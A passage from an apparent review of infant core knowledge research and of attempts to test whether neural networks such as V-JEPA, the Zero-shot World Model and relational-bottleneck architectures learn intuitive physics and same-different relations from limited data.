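Another experiment used a toy rabbit that passed behind a screen with a window in its upper half. Infants aged five and a half months looked longer when a tall rabbit failed to appear in the window than when a short one did. Other infants first saw two identical rabbits, one on each side of the screen, and then watched the same events. These infants looked equally at both events, perhaps because they realised that one rabbit could have stopped before the window and a second come out on the far side. The appearance of the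 events therefore cannot explain the difference between the groups.

Margoni and colleagues accept that researchers must rule out simpler explanations case by case. Other measures also provide contrary evidence. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* used pupil widening as a sign of surprise, and found expectations about hidden objects at 18 months but not at 10. In *Predicting the outcomes of physical events*, Hood and colleagues dropped a toy behind a screen and let children search for it. Two-year-olds ignored a barrier that would have stopped the toy's fall, while children of two and a half succeeded. Two-year-olds can easily reach behind a screen, so clumsiness does not explain their failure. The looking experiments therefore do not measure knowledge that a child can already use to plan a search.

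### Helpers and hinderers

The social part of the hypothesis has weaker support. In a 2007 experiment, Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a wooden character trying to climb a hill. A second character pushed the climber up, and a third pushed it down. The infants could then reach for either the second or the third, and all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper. Many psychologists took this as evidence that infants evaluate others' behaviour before they can talk.

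ManyBabies, an international network of infant laboratories, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. Its fourth project, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, included 567 infants from 37 laboratories, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. In the social version, 49 per cent chose the helper. In a version where the characters pushed a lifeless object, 56 per cent chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. The study concludes that the preference is weaker than earlier estimates, develops later or does not exist.

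This is strong evidence against an early preference for helpers in the hill experiment, but it does not refute core social knowledge as a whole. Spelke had already questioned the usual interpretation, noting that infants may look at or touch a helper because it ended a dull series of failures. Spelke's case for such knowledge relies more on experiments on imitation and comforting. For example, four-month-olds looked longer at a character that had imitated another than at one that had responded differently. But Spelke co-authored most of the main experiments of this kind, and the hill experiment shows how much a result from small groups can change when many laboratories repeat it.

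### The argument from thin experience

The argument for innateness has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Infants have a certain competence, such as object permanence, at an early age.
2. Their experience before that age is too thin to teach it.
3. Therefore the competence is innate.

The first premise depends on the looking experiments, but most of the findings on solidity and hidden objects come from infants who have already had months of visual experience, including five-month-olds. Some evidence does come from newborns, who can perceive a partly hidden moving rod as one object under special conditions of flickering motion.

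The second premise is harder to assess because learners differ in how much experience they need. By one estimate, three months of waking life amount to about 870 hours of visual experience, so a five-month-old has had over 1,400 hours. A psychologist who has only considered learners with weak inductive biases may underestimate what can be learned in that time.

Experimenters can test the premise directly by controlling what an animal sees from birth, a method called controlled rearing. In the 1950s and 1960s, Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk raised rats in the dark, then placed them on a platform between a shallow drop and one that looked deep. A sheet of glass over the deep side kept the animals from falling. When the rats first saw light, they avoided the deep side. Kittens raised in the dark walked on both sides at first, but began to avoid the deep side as their vision improved, even though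 they had never fallen there. Neither the rats nor the kittens could have learned from falling that visible drops are dangerous.

### Chicks and networks with the same experience

Justin Wood's group at Indiana University has made controlled rearing much more precise. Chicks can walk almost as soon as they hatch, and they imprint on, or become attached to, the first conspicuous moving thing they see. Wood raised chicks in chambers with display screens for walls, where the only object was a computer-generated shape that turned through a small range of angles. In the second week, one screen showed that shape from a new angle while another showed an unfamiliar shape. In results from 2013, the chicks stayed closer to the familiar shape even when it was shown from many angles they had never seen.

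Wood's group tested whether such limited experience, one object seen from a few angles, is enough for learning to recognise shapes. They built a copy of the chamber in a video-game engine, recorded what a simulated chick would see as it moved around, and trained neural networks on those images. In a 2021 study, convolutional networks trained this way solved the same recognition tasks as the chicks. In 2023, Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood obtained the same result with vision transformers, which have fewer built-in assumptions about images. Their training objective rewarded the network for giving similar vectors to images that were close together in time, and so for treating successive views as views of the same thing.

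The second premise is therefore false for recognising an object from new angles, because a fairly general learner can learn to do this from the chick's experience. This does not prove that chicks learn the same way, and a probe helped the networks by reading out which object was in view.

Tests of object permanence gave a different result. In 2024, Wood and colleagues, including Spelke, raised some chicks in a virtual world where no object ever passed behind another, and these chicks still passed the tests. Other chicks saw objects disappear behind a screen and reappear somewhere else thousands of times, and never saw a normal event. They also behaved as if a hidden object stayed where it had gone. A network that learned only to predict what it would see next should have learned from the same experience that hidden objects jump. The second premise holds here, because the chicks' visual experience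 did not teach object permanence and, in the second group, contradicted it.

The experiment shows that a brain can have object permanence without learning it from sight, but it doesn't show that human brains do. A chick must follow its mother within a day or so of hatching, while a human baby can't move around for months and has much more time to learn.

### Innate content, innate machinery and maturation

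*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes innate content (concepts and representations) from innate learning machinery (objectives, architectures and programs). In a neural network, innate content would be initial weights that let the network keep track of hidden objects before any training. Innate machinery might be an objective of predicting the next video frame and an architecture that can store information from earlier frames. A network with only this machinery would not keep track of hidden objects at first, but would learn to because doing so improves its predictions.

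An ability that appears early could be innate or learned. Aw and colleagues trained a network on video from cameras worn by young children, and it learned, among other things, that the parts of an object move together. Another type of network, trained on the same video, did much worse on their physics test. What can be learned from experience therefore depends on the learner's design. The test did not cover object permanence.

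Maturation, which differs from both, is growth on a biological timetable that needs no specific lessons, as when a child's teeth come through. An ability can therefore appear late without being learned. Most infants begin to perceive depth from the differences between their two eyes' images at 10 to 20 weeks, but the age alone does not show how much of this is due to maturation and how much to practice. An ability can also be learned before birth. For example, newborns respond differently to different languages because they have heard speech in the womb.

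Brain activity before birth also makes it harder to separate innate knowledge from learned knowledge. In fetal mice, cells in the retina produce waves of activity that resemble the patterns an animal sees as it moves forward. These waves could train the visual system before the eyes open. Spelke conjectures that similar activity might simulate solid objects moving and colliding. If so, the brain would learn about objects from data it generates itself. An engineer could imitate this by training a network on simulated scenes before giving it any real ones.

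### Start-up software

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), by Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman, applied this research to AI. They argued that machines need the "start-up software" that children have early in life, including intuitive physics and intuitive psychology. They left open whether children are born with these abilities or learn them early, because either way a machine that had them could learn later tasks faster.

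For physics, their main candidate is a mental version of a game engine, the program that moves objects around in a video game. To judge whether a tower of blocks will fall, the system simulates it many times, with slightly different guesses about where each block is. If the tower falls in 70 of 100 simulations, the system estimates a 70 per cent chance that it will fall. The system can also start from what happened and search for the hidden weights or positions that would best explain it.

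The corresponding idea in psychology is that people choose actions whose rewards outweigh the effort required. Suppose someone will climb a wall of difficulty 5 for toy A but not for toy B, and will climb a wall of difficulty 2 for B. Then A is worth at least 5 to them, and B is worth between 2 and 5. Infants may reason similarly. In an experiment that Spelke describes, 10-month-olds saw an agent make more effort for one target than for another, and expected it to choose the first when both were equally easy to reach.

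The proposal is specific about which abilities a machine should have, and fairly specific about how a simulation could provide them. It doesn't settle whether engineers should write the simulator by hand or train a network to do the same job. It also doesn't explain how the system should turn a camera image into the list of objects that a game engine needs.

### Marcus's list of primitives

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that AlphaZero's designers had given it the rules of each game and a method for searching through possible moves. Many people saw AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, as proof that a system can learn without built-in knowledge. Marcus then listed ten things that might need to be innate in a more general system. The last column gives an existing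 way to build each one, where there is an obvious candidate.

| Proposed primitive | Meaning | Possible implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Separate things in the world | Slots, or nodes in a graph |
| Structured representations | Wholes made of parts in definite roles, as in "dog bites man" | Trees or graphs |
| Operations over variables | Rules that apply to any value, such as "double x" | Ordinary program code |
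| Types and tokens | The difference between cups in general and this cup | A separate node for each cup |
| Sets, places, paths, obstacles and lasting individuals | The basic elements of a scene through time | Several partial methods |
| Affordances | What an object can be used for | None standard |
| Contiguity in space and time | Connections between neighbouring places and moments | Local connections, as in convolution |
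| Causality | What makes what happen | Causal graphs, if someone supplies the variables |
| Translational invariance | An object is the same wherever it appears | Convolution followed by pooling |
| Cost–benefit analysis | Weighing gains against costs | Planning algorithms |

Some of Marcus's ten items give an engineer much more guidance than others. Translational invariance is a mathematical property, and convolution comes close to guaranteeing it. "Causality" is closer to the name of a research field, since it leaves open which causes the system should represent and how it should find them. Marcus offered the list as a starting point for research rather than a design, and did not specify how the parts should work together.

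Spelke's object principles are narrower than either proposal and in one respect easier to build. Once a system has a list of objects with positions, an engineer can enforce continuity by forbidding jumps between frames, or encourage it by penalizing them.

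## Whether machines can learn infants' physics from video

If a general-purpose network can learn from video that objects persist, hold together and block one another, engineers may not need to build those principles in. The argument that infants see too little of the world to learn them would also be weaker. Researchers have tried several designs, from one that takes already identified objects as input to others that take only video frames.

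### Prediction error as a measure of surprise

Researchers judge an infant's surprise by how long the infant looks. For a network, they use prediction error. The network receives the earlier frames of a video and predicts the later ones, and the program measures how far off the prediction was:

surprise = distance(predicted later frames, actual later frames)

The program can calculate the distance using either pixels or the vectors that a network computes from the frames. For a long video, it calculates one error for each overlapping stretch and takes the average or the maximum.

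A crowded scene is harder to predict than an empty one, even when nothing impossible happens in it, so researchers compare two videos that differ in a single event. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen in both videos but comes out the other side in only one. The network is correct if its prediction error is higher for the impossible video, so random guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

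Even a matched pair can give a misleading result, because a network might predict all sudden turns poorly. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) therefore made four versions of each scene in *IntPhys 2*. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick obstacle, and either changes course or carries straight on. The ball can't carry straight on if the obstacle is there, or change course if it isn't. A network that has a high error for every change of course gets one pair right and the other wrong, so it does no better than guessing.

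### PLATO and ready-made objects

PLATO, which Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2022, was built to represent scenes as objects. Its designers supplied masks showing which pixels belonged to which object, and the network turned each object into a separate vector and predicted how the vectors would change. After training on computer-generated videos of normal events, it made larger prediction errors on impossible ones. Piloto and colleagues also trained versions that described the whole scene without dividing it into objects, and these did much worse. They concluded that learning the physics depended on representing objects. But because the masks already identified the objects, PLATO didn't have to find them itself, as slots are meant to do.

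### V-JEPA and prediction in feature space

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested a network with no masks and no object module. V-JEPA, developed at Meta, is a vision transformer that learns by filling in hidden parts of ordinary videos. An encoder f turns the visible part V into vectors. A predictor p then estimates the vectors that a second encoder f̄ computes for the hidden part H, and training reduces the sum of the absolute differences:

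loss = ‖p(f(V)) − f̄(H)‖₁

The weights of f̄ are a running average of those of f. Because the network predicts vectors instead of pixels, it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves.

V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98 per cent of pairs on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. It scored 66 per cent on GRASP and 62 per cent on InfLevel-lab, two other benchmarks. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two multimodal (vision-language) models did little better than untrained networks. Untrained networks are a useful control because they can score above chance, which is 50 per cent. They averaged 58 per cent on GRASP's tests of support, for example, so the possible and impossible videos must differ in ways that a network can detect without having learned any physics.

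The results varied by principle. A somewhat smaller V-JEPA scored 86 per cent on object permanence in IntPhys, compared with 51 per cent for untrained networks. On solidity and collisions in GRASP, it was not reliably better than an untrained network. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the main cause was the low frame rate, and that such interactions may also be rare in the training videos.

V-JEPA scored above 70 per cent on every IntPhys property even when it was trained on only 128 hours of distinct footage, repeated many times. Garrido and colleagues conclude that core knowledge need not be hard-wired.

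The number of earlier frames was chosen separately for each model and property to give the best score, and this choice greatly affects the results. *Time-JEPA* (2026) instead used two frames to predict the next fourteen in every test, and V-JEPA scored 50.7 per cent on GRASP. Two frames may be too few to show what went behind a screen, so this low score does not prove that V-JEPA learned nothing.

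### IntPhys 2 and the limits of prediction error

IntPhys 2 has 1,416 videos that test permanence, solidity, continuous motion and whether objects keep their properties. The scenes are more realistic than those of IntPhys, objects stay hidden for longer, and the camera sometimes moves. The table shows each model's best result, as a percentage.

| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 |
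| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 |
| Human annotators | – | 96.4 |

These scores show that V-JEPA, which was near-perfect on IntPhys, did not do as well on richer scenes. They date from 2025, so they do not measure what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

Training on the kind of video a child sees did not help. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained V-JEPA on 472 hours from cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50 per cent on IntPhys 2, compared with 54 per cent for the V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of online tutorials and 52 per cent for V-JEPA 2, trained on more than a million hours. Su and colleagues suggest that networks may also need data on the child's own movements, but acknowledge that 472 hours is far less than a child sees.

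A network's features may contain information that its prediction error does not reveal. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), classifiers trained on the features of several video models scored roughly 55 to 68 per cent on IntPhys 2. Scores also depend on the type of classifier. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) applied three types to V-JEPA 2's features and obtained 41, 57 and 78 per cent.

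Prediction error can also be high for the wrong reasons. For *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models?*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) made videos of a ball above either a solid platform or an opening. The ball either stops at platform height or falls past it.

| Setting | Ball stops | Ball falls |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible | Impossible |
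| Opening | Impossible | Possible |

V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error when the ball stopped, in both settings. Stopping was impossible over the opening but possible over the platform, so the model's error was higher for the impossible event only over the opening. Hristov and colleagues also used a single error threshold to classify videos as impossible. This was 81 per cent accurate over the opening and 27 per cent accurate over the platform, an average of 54 per cent.

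Another test replaced stretches of video with a single repeated frame. The average error was higher on the still versions than on the originals, although nothing in them moved. The familiarity objection to looking-time studies is similar.

Prediction error still carries some information. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) tested two models that predict the effects of actions in three simple simulated tasks. In every task, the models' errors rose more when an object jumped to a new place than when something changed colour.

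### The Zero-shot World Model

The Zero-shot World Model, which Aw and colleagues developed at Stanford, learns from pairs of frames 150 to 450 milliseconds apart. Each frame has 1,024 patches of 8 by 8 pixels. The network, Ψ, receives the whole first frame and a random 10 per cent of the patches from the second, about 102 of them. It then predicts the full second frame. The loss is the mean squared error on the hidden patches:

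loss = average of ‖f₂ − Ψ(f₁, visible patches of f₂)‖²

The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the few patches revealed from the second frame mainly show how things have moved. Ten patches are often enough to determine most of the rest of that frame. In a test on 100 online videos, revealing 1 per cent of the second frame cut the prediction error on the remaining patches by 65 per cent, and revealing 10 per cent cut it by about 90 per cent.

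"Zero-shot" means that the model performs tasks without any examples of them. Aw and colleagues wrote short programs instead of training a classifier for each task. Each program perturbs the input slightly, compares the network's predictions with and without the change, and aggregates the difference into an answer.

The simplest program finds where a point has moved between two frames. It runs the network with and without a small white dot added at that point in the first frame. The point's new position is where the two predictions differ most. The displacement is called optical flow. The same program gives depth when applied to images from two cameras side by side, because nearer points shift more between the two views.

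### Moving one patch to find an object

The program for finding objects uses imagined movement. Suppose a photograph shows a mug on a table, and the program has to find all the pixels that belong to the mug.

1. Perturb: the program copies a patch of the mug into an otherwise hidden second frame, 30 pixels to the right of where it was. It also reveals the corners of the image unchanged, which indicates that the camera has not moved. The network fills in the rest.
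2. Compare: the program computes the optical flow between the photograph and the predicted frame. If the network has learned how objects move, the whole mug shifts by about 30 pixels and the table stays where it is.
3. Aggregate: the program keeps every pixel whose flow exceeds a threshold. It repeats the procedure in eight directions and combines the results.

Without the corners, the network could treat the displaced patch as the result of the camera turning, and shift the entire picture.

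### Training data and results

Aw and colleagues trained the model on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 children, mostly between five months and three years old. They also trained a version on 132 hours from one child, recorded between the ages of 9 and 30 months. For comparison, they trained another on about 7,000 hours of more varied video. The table gives results for the billion-parameter version, alongside supervised systems, which learn from labelled examples.

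| Task | Children's video | Varied video | Supervised systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical flow (% of points located correctly) | 65.0 | 74.0 | DPFlow 62.5, CoTracker3 58.0 |
| Depth (% of pairs ordered correctly) | 89.3 | 96.1 | MiDaS-CNN 88.3, FoundationStereo 100 |
| Finding objects (average overlap with the true object, %) | 50.0 | 61.0 | Mask2Former 50.6, SAM2 62.2 |

The version trained on one child's video performed about as well on most tasks, even when training went through the video once, in order of the child's age, with clips shuffled only within periods of a day or less.

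Some of the comparisons favor the Zero-shot World Model more than they appear to. CoTracker3 normally tracks points through a whole video, and it scored 74.5 when given all the frames instead of two. MiDaS-CNN estimated depth from one image, while the Zero-shot World Model used two. FoundationStereo also used two and made no mistakes.

The Zero-shot World Model's results stand out least on finding objects. DINOv3, a newer relative of the network behind DINOSAUR, scored 48.4 after training on the same children's video, with a program finding objects by grouping patches that had similar vectors. It scored 51.9 with sharper images. But the Zero-shot World Model performed all three tasks without labels, after training on less visual experience than most children get in their first year.

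Aw and colleagues built a physics test from 100 pairs of photographs of a hand moving objects on a table. It covers whether an object moves as a whole, whether things fall or travel along when their support moves, and whether a pushed object moves others it touches but not those separate from it. The network receives the first photograph, the hand's new position and some unchanged background. Its prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than to the first photograph.

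By this measure, the model trained on children's video was right 95 per cent of the time. V-JEPA 2 scored 96 per cent with its usual training data but only 37 per cent when trained on the children's video, although its score was calculated by comparing feature vectors instead of pixels. The test is lenient, since a blurry prediction passes if it moves the right object in roughly the right way. On a finer measure, predictions about support were less accurate than predictions about an object moving as a whole.

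The test leaves out object permanence, which would require memory of more than two frames. It also leaves out mass, because a hand can push a heavy object as easily as a light one. Aw and colleagues tried 12 further scenes without a hand. The model predicted that a heavy object would knock a light one away, and that a light object would stop against a heavy one. They describe this result as preliminary and did not quantify it.

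### Where the helpful assumption lies

The network is a standard vision transformer, with no slots, no graph and no special treatment of objects. Aw and colleagues tested where its ability comes from by changing which patches they hid during training. They also replaced their three-step programs with a simpler method that matches patches with similar vectors. All the models in this table have the same architecture, 170 million parameters and the same training videos.

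| Hidden during training | Flow, matching | Flow, three steps | Depth, matching | Depth, three steps | Objects, matching | Objects, three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the second frame only | 52.6 | 61.6 | 87.2 | 94.2 | 41.7 | 49.6 |
| 90% of both frames | 34.4 | 54.2 | 69.5 | 71.8 | 37.9 | 47.9 |
| 45% of both frames | 12.7 | 48.2 | 54.3 | 73.8 | 16.3 | 21.3 |

The networks in the first and last rows received the same number of patches, equal to 1.1 frames, so the rise in the score for finding objects from 21.3 to 49.6 came from how the patches were arranged. With 45 per cent of both frames hidden, the network can often fill a gap from the surrounding patches, but with nearly all of the second frame hidden, it has to infer how things moved.

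The useful inductive bias therefore lies in the training task and in the readout, the programs that extract answers from the network. The readout also contains some knowledge about objects, because its program for finding them defines an object as whatever moves together, which is Spelke's principle of cohesion. Engineers wrote that definition, and the network learned which pixels it applies to. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution might have given children similar readouts as fixed neural circuits, but that children might also learn them.

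### Multimodal models and video generators

Other researchers have tested whether large multimodal models acquire the same knowledge from text and images. For *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,503 questions on 12 abilities and tested 230 models on them. People did well on all 12. The models did worse on abilities that children develop early, such as object permanence, than on later ones, such as mechanical reasoning. Larger models had less of an advantage over smaller ones on the early abilities, and sometimes had none. When Li and colleagues altered images so that the correct answer changed, the results suggested that larger models were relying on shortcuts.

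The benchmark orders abilities by Piaget's stages, so it does not directly test Spelke's hypothesis. It counts understanding what others want as a late ability, while Spelke includes agents' goals in core knowledge. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

More recent models have had trouble with other physics tests. *Principia* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a video broke a physical law. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged about 55 per cent of scenes correctly, and Gemini 3 Flash 66 per cent. *PhysMind* (2026) used pairs of scenes that start with objects in the same places but end differently because of a hidden property such as friction. GPT-5.5 got both scenes right in 22.4 per cent of pairs, about the same as random guessing (22.9 per cent). *PhysMind* requires more knowledge of physics than infants are said to have. Neither study tested the stronger models that Google and OpenAI have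 since released.

Video generators can also be trained on these principles directly. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) created 1.5 million short animations in which hidden objects persist and solid ones block each other, then used the animations to train a model that continues a video from its first half. In a blind comparison, 20 people ranked it first among four video-continuation models and third among 14 video models overall. The ranking does not measure how often its physics was right, and the test scenes came from the same 150 templates as the training data. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) included kinds of task that were not in the training data. Training on more examples improved performance on these tasks, but the gains levelled off well below human performance.

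### What this means for core knowledge

These experiments bear mainly on one premise of the argument for innateness, that infants' experience is too limited to teach them what they know. The Zero-shot World Model is good evidence against this premise for cohesion, support and the transfer of a push, since a network with the right training task learned them from a few hundred hours of video. The evidence on object permanence is weaker, because V-JEPA seemed to learn it for simple scenes, but mostly from online videos that infants don't watch, and it did not succeed on IntPhys 2. The evidence on solidity is weaker still. None of these video-trained networks was tested on number, places or social relationships.

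The children's videos also start too late for a close comparison. The youngest children wearing cameras were about five months old, and the single child was nine months old when recording began. The infants in the drawbridge experiment were five and a half months old, so they had to rely on what they had seen before they could crawl. The videos may show different things from what those infants had seen, even though the amount of experience is similar.

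A network's success also does not show that infants learn the same thing from what they see. Wood's chicks, for example, did not learn object permanence from what they saw. A network's failure is equally inconclusive, because a different network may succeed with the same data, as the Zero-shot World Model did where V-JEPA 2 failed.

The order in which abilities appear might provide better evidence. In the smaller Zero-shot World Model, depth perception made 80 per cent of its total improvement within the first 5 per cent of training. Physics reached the same point after 9 per cent of training, optical flow after 17 per cent and finding objects after 70 per cent. Part of this order reflects how hard each test is. Aw and colleagues propose comparing the order with children's development, but that would require giving children and networks the same tests at matching stages.

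## Learning abstract relations from a few examples

An abstract relation can hold between things of any kind. Two hearts can be the same, and so can two musical notes or two nonsense syllables, although the pairs have nothing else in common. Solidity, by contrast, applies only to physical objects. Because "same" and "different" apply to anything, researchers usually use them to test whether a network has learned a relation or only examples of it.

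People learn abstract relations early. In a 1999 experiment by Gary Marcus and colleagues, seven-month-olds heard syllables in the pattern ABA, such as "ga ni ga" and "li na li", and could then tell that pattern from ABB in new syllables. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that three-month-olds and even honeybees can learn to distinguish two matching objects from two different ones.

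### Learning the examples but not the relation

Suppose a network trains on pairs made from two pictures, a heart and a star. There are four ordered pairs, two labelled "same" and two "different". The rule "same if the pictures match" fits all four, but so does "same if both are hearts or both are stars". The rules differ only on new pictures, such as a pair of moons, which would be "different" under the second rule. More training pictures don't necessarily solve the problem, because a large network can store a longer list of pictures or rely on visual details that happen to accompany matching pairs.

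In *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*, Puebla and Bowers (2024) took ResNet-50, a convolutional network that had already learned to classify photographs, and trained it on 28,000 images of two outlined shapes. It was 99.0 per cent accurate on new images of the same kind, but averaged 68.9 per cent on 13 other kinds, such as arrows and filled polygons. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

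Separating the objects helped only a little. Of six models that Puebla and Bowers classed as object-centric, the best averaged 79.8 per cent on the 13 other kinds of shapes. A model that compared pairs of slots from Slot Attention averaged 67.2 per cent, slightly less than ResNet-50. In a harder task, the models had to find which of two pairs showed the same relation as a third pair. The slot model did no better than chance, even on the kind of shapes it had trained on.

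### The relational bottleneck

*The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) proposes preventing a network from using rules that depend on the features of individual items. A relational bottleneck is any mechanism that passes only the relations between items to the later layers. The relation is usually an inner product, which multiplies the matching numbers in two vectors and adds up the results.

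Suppose an encoder represents four pictures as the vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (0.6, 0.8) and D = (−0.8, 0.6). The inner product of each vector with itself is 1. A · B is 0, and so is C · D, because −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. The sequence ABA therefore gives this comparison matrix:

| | First item | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| First item | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second item | 0 | 1 | 0 |
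| Third item | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The sequence CDC gives the same matrix as ABA. If the later layers have learned to recognise ABA, they must also recognise CDC, because their input is identical. ABB gives a different matrix, with rows 1 0 0, 0 1 1 and 0 1 1.

The encoder still matters, because the bottleneck guarantees the same answer only when the comparisons are the same. If D were (0.8, 0.6), for example, C · D would be 0.96, and CDC would look almost like three copies of one picture.

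### Learning "same" from four problems

The Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN), which Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020), in *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, introduced, applies the bottleneck to pictures that arrive one at a time:

1. An encoder turns the current picture into a vector.
2. The program takes the inner product of this vector with the vector of each earlier picture in a memory.
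3. Each earlier picture has a tag, a vector written by a recurrent network called the controller. The program averages the tags, giving more weight to pictures that resemble the current one, and attaches a number that indicates how close the match is.
4. The controller receives the averaged tag and the number, but never the picture's vector. It uses them to write later tags and to give the final answer.

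In the sequence dog, cat, dog, the third picture retrieves mainly the first picture's tag. The same happens in plane, car, plane, so the controller can handle both sequences the same way.

Webb, Sinha and Cohen used pictures of 100 written characters and kept some of them out of training. In the most extreme test of "same" and "different", the ESBN trained on two characters, which allow only four problems, and was then tested on 10,000 problems made from the other 98. It scored at least 95 per cent on this and three harder tasks, including completing a pattern such as ABA. The other networks, including a transformer, did not generalise under the most extreme conditions, though some did well after training on more characters. The ESBN also needed only 100 to 200 training updates, while the others needed thousands or tens of thousands on the harder tasks.

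This is close to human sample efficiency, since young children typically learn relational tasks from fewer than 20 examples, according to the 2023 review by Webb and colleagues. The review also describes an experiment in which networks learned to count out a requested number of objects. Children learn the first few numbers slowly and then, at around five, quickly learn to count larger sets. The ESBN showed the same speed-up, but a transformer took about the same time to learn each number.

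However, Puebla and Bowers found that the ESBN detected sameness only in a very narrow sense. When each shape was in the centre of its own image, the network learned the task and generalised perfectly to all 13 other kinds. When the shapes were in random positions, it could not learn the task at all. In another test, changing one pixel in one of two identical images switched its output from "same" to "different". Training had barely altered the encoder, so the network had learned to use a built-in comparison of whole images.

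Supporters of the ESBN reply that it assumes another system has already separated the objects. A successor that takes its objects from Slot Attention averaged 73.9 per cent on the 13 other kinds in Puebla and Bowers's tests. This was better than ResNet-50's score but far below the near-perfect results on centred characters.

### What the bottleneck throws away

A network that receives only comparisons cannot determine whether the repeated picture was a dog or a plane. It may also lose information about the relation itself. *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks* (Kerg, Mittal and colleagues, 2022) tested CoRelNet, which computes a comparison matrix and feeds it directly into a small network. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on shapes that were not in the training data.

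| Task | CoRelNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Are two objects the same? | 94.7 | 96.3 |
| Do two rows follow the same pattern, such as AAB? | 97.7 | 50.3 |
| Do two objects share a colour, a shape, both or neither? | 47.2 | 89.1 |

CoRelNet represents each pair of objects with one number, so an intermediate value could mean that the objects share a colour or a shape. A plain inner product also can't represent asymmetric relations such as "larger than", because a · b equals b · a.

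Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*, address both problems by adapting a transformer's attention. The Abstractor compares items through separate learned maps Q and K, so the comparison can depend on direction, and it makes several such comparisons in parallel. It also changes the message that item i receives:

- ordinary attention: mᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Vhⱼ
- relational cross-attention: mᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ

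The vector sⱼ is a symbol that identifies item j, for example by its position, without describing it. In one test, 64 random vectors had a hidden order, and the networks trained on half of the possible pairs. The Abstractor learned to order pairs that were not in its training data. The standard CoRelNet could not learn the task, but a version with separate maps for the two items could.

A sentence's meaning depends on both its words and the relations between them. Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026), in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, therefore used relational attention in only some of a transformer's heads, the attention operations that run in parallel. After training on 10 million words, their best mixed model scored 70.66 per cent on a grammar test, and the best standard transformer scored 68.16. The models also differed in other components, so the relational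 heads may not account for the whole gain. Increasing the share of relational heads tended to lower the score, and standard transformers predicted people's reading times slightly better.

People's reasoning about relations also depends on content. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) taught 40 people an ordering of seven items, then asked them which of two items ranked higher. Accuracy rose with the distance between the two items, as if people were reading positions off a mental scale. When the items were new and the relations were shown on the screen, accuracy fell with distance, as if people were reasoning step by step. Most of the language models they tested showed the same two patterns.

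Familiar content can also interfere. When Russin and colleagues gave a small transformer an order that reversed one it had learned, its immediate answers followed the learned order, and it needed intermediate reasoning steps to follow the new one. People make similar mistakes in many kinds of reasoning. A strict bottleneck would prevent these mistakes, which might make a machine reason better but less like a person.

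### Whether ordinary networks now match it

Changing the training procedure can help a network without a bottleneck. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) trained small convolutional networks on ten kinds of shape. With ordinary training, the networks mostly stayed near chance even on those kinds. With meta-learning, which searches for initial weights that adapt quickly to each of many tasks, a six-layer network trained on the same data scored almost perfectly. When one kind of shape was left out of training, the network scored about 95 per cent on the omitted kind in seven of ten cases. It did worse on arrows, lines and scrambled shapes.

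Pretraining on large datasets also helps. Tartaglini and colleagues took CLIP, already trained on images and captions, and trained it further on pairs of squiggles in random positions. It averaged 97.8 per cent accuracy on handwritten characters, textured shapes and photographs of objects. Networks with the same architecture but no pretraining stayed at chance even on squiggles.

The result depended on the images used in the further training. After training on photographs, CLIP scored 50 per cent on squiggles, probably because it had learned to compare colour and texture. Puebla and Bowers also trained CLIP on outlined shapes, but it averaged only 72.7 per cent on their 13 other kinds of image, including several that Tartaglini and colleagues had not tested. CLIP can therefore recognise sameness in a wider range of positions than the ESBN, but it does not do so reliably for every kind of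 image.

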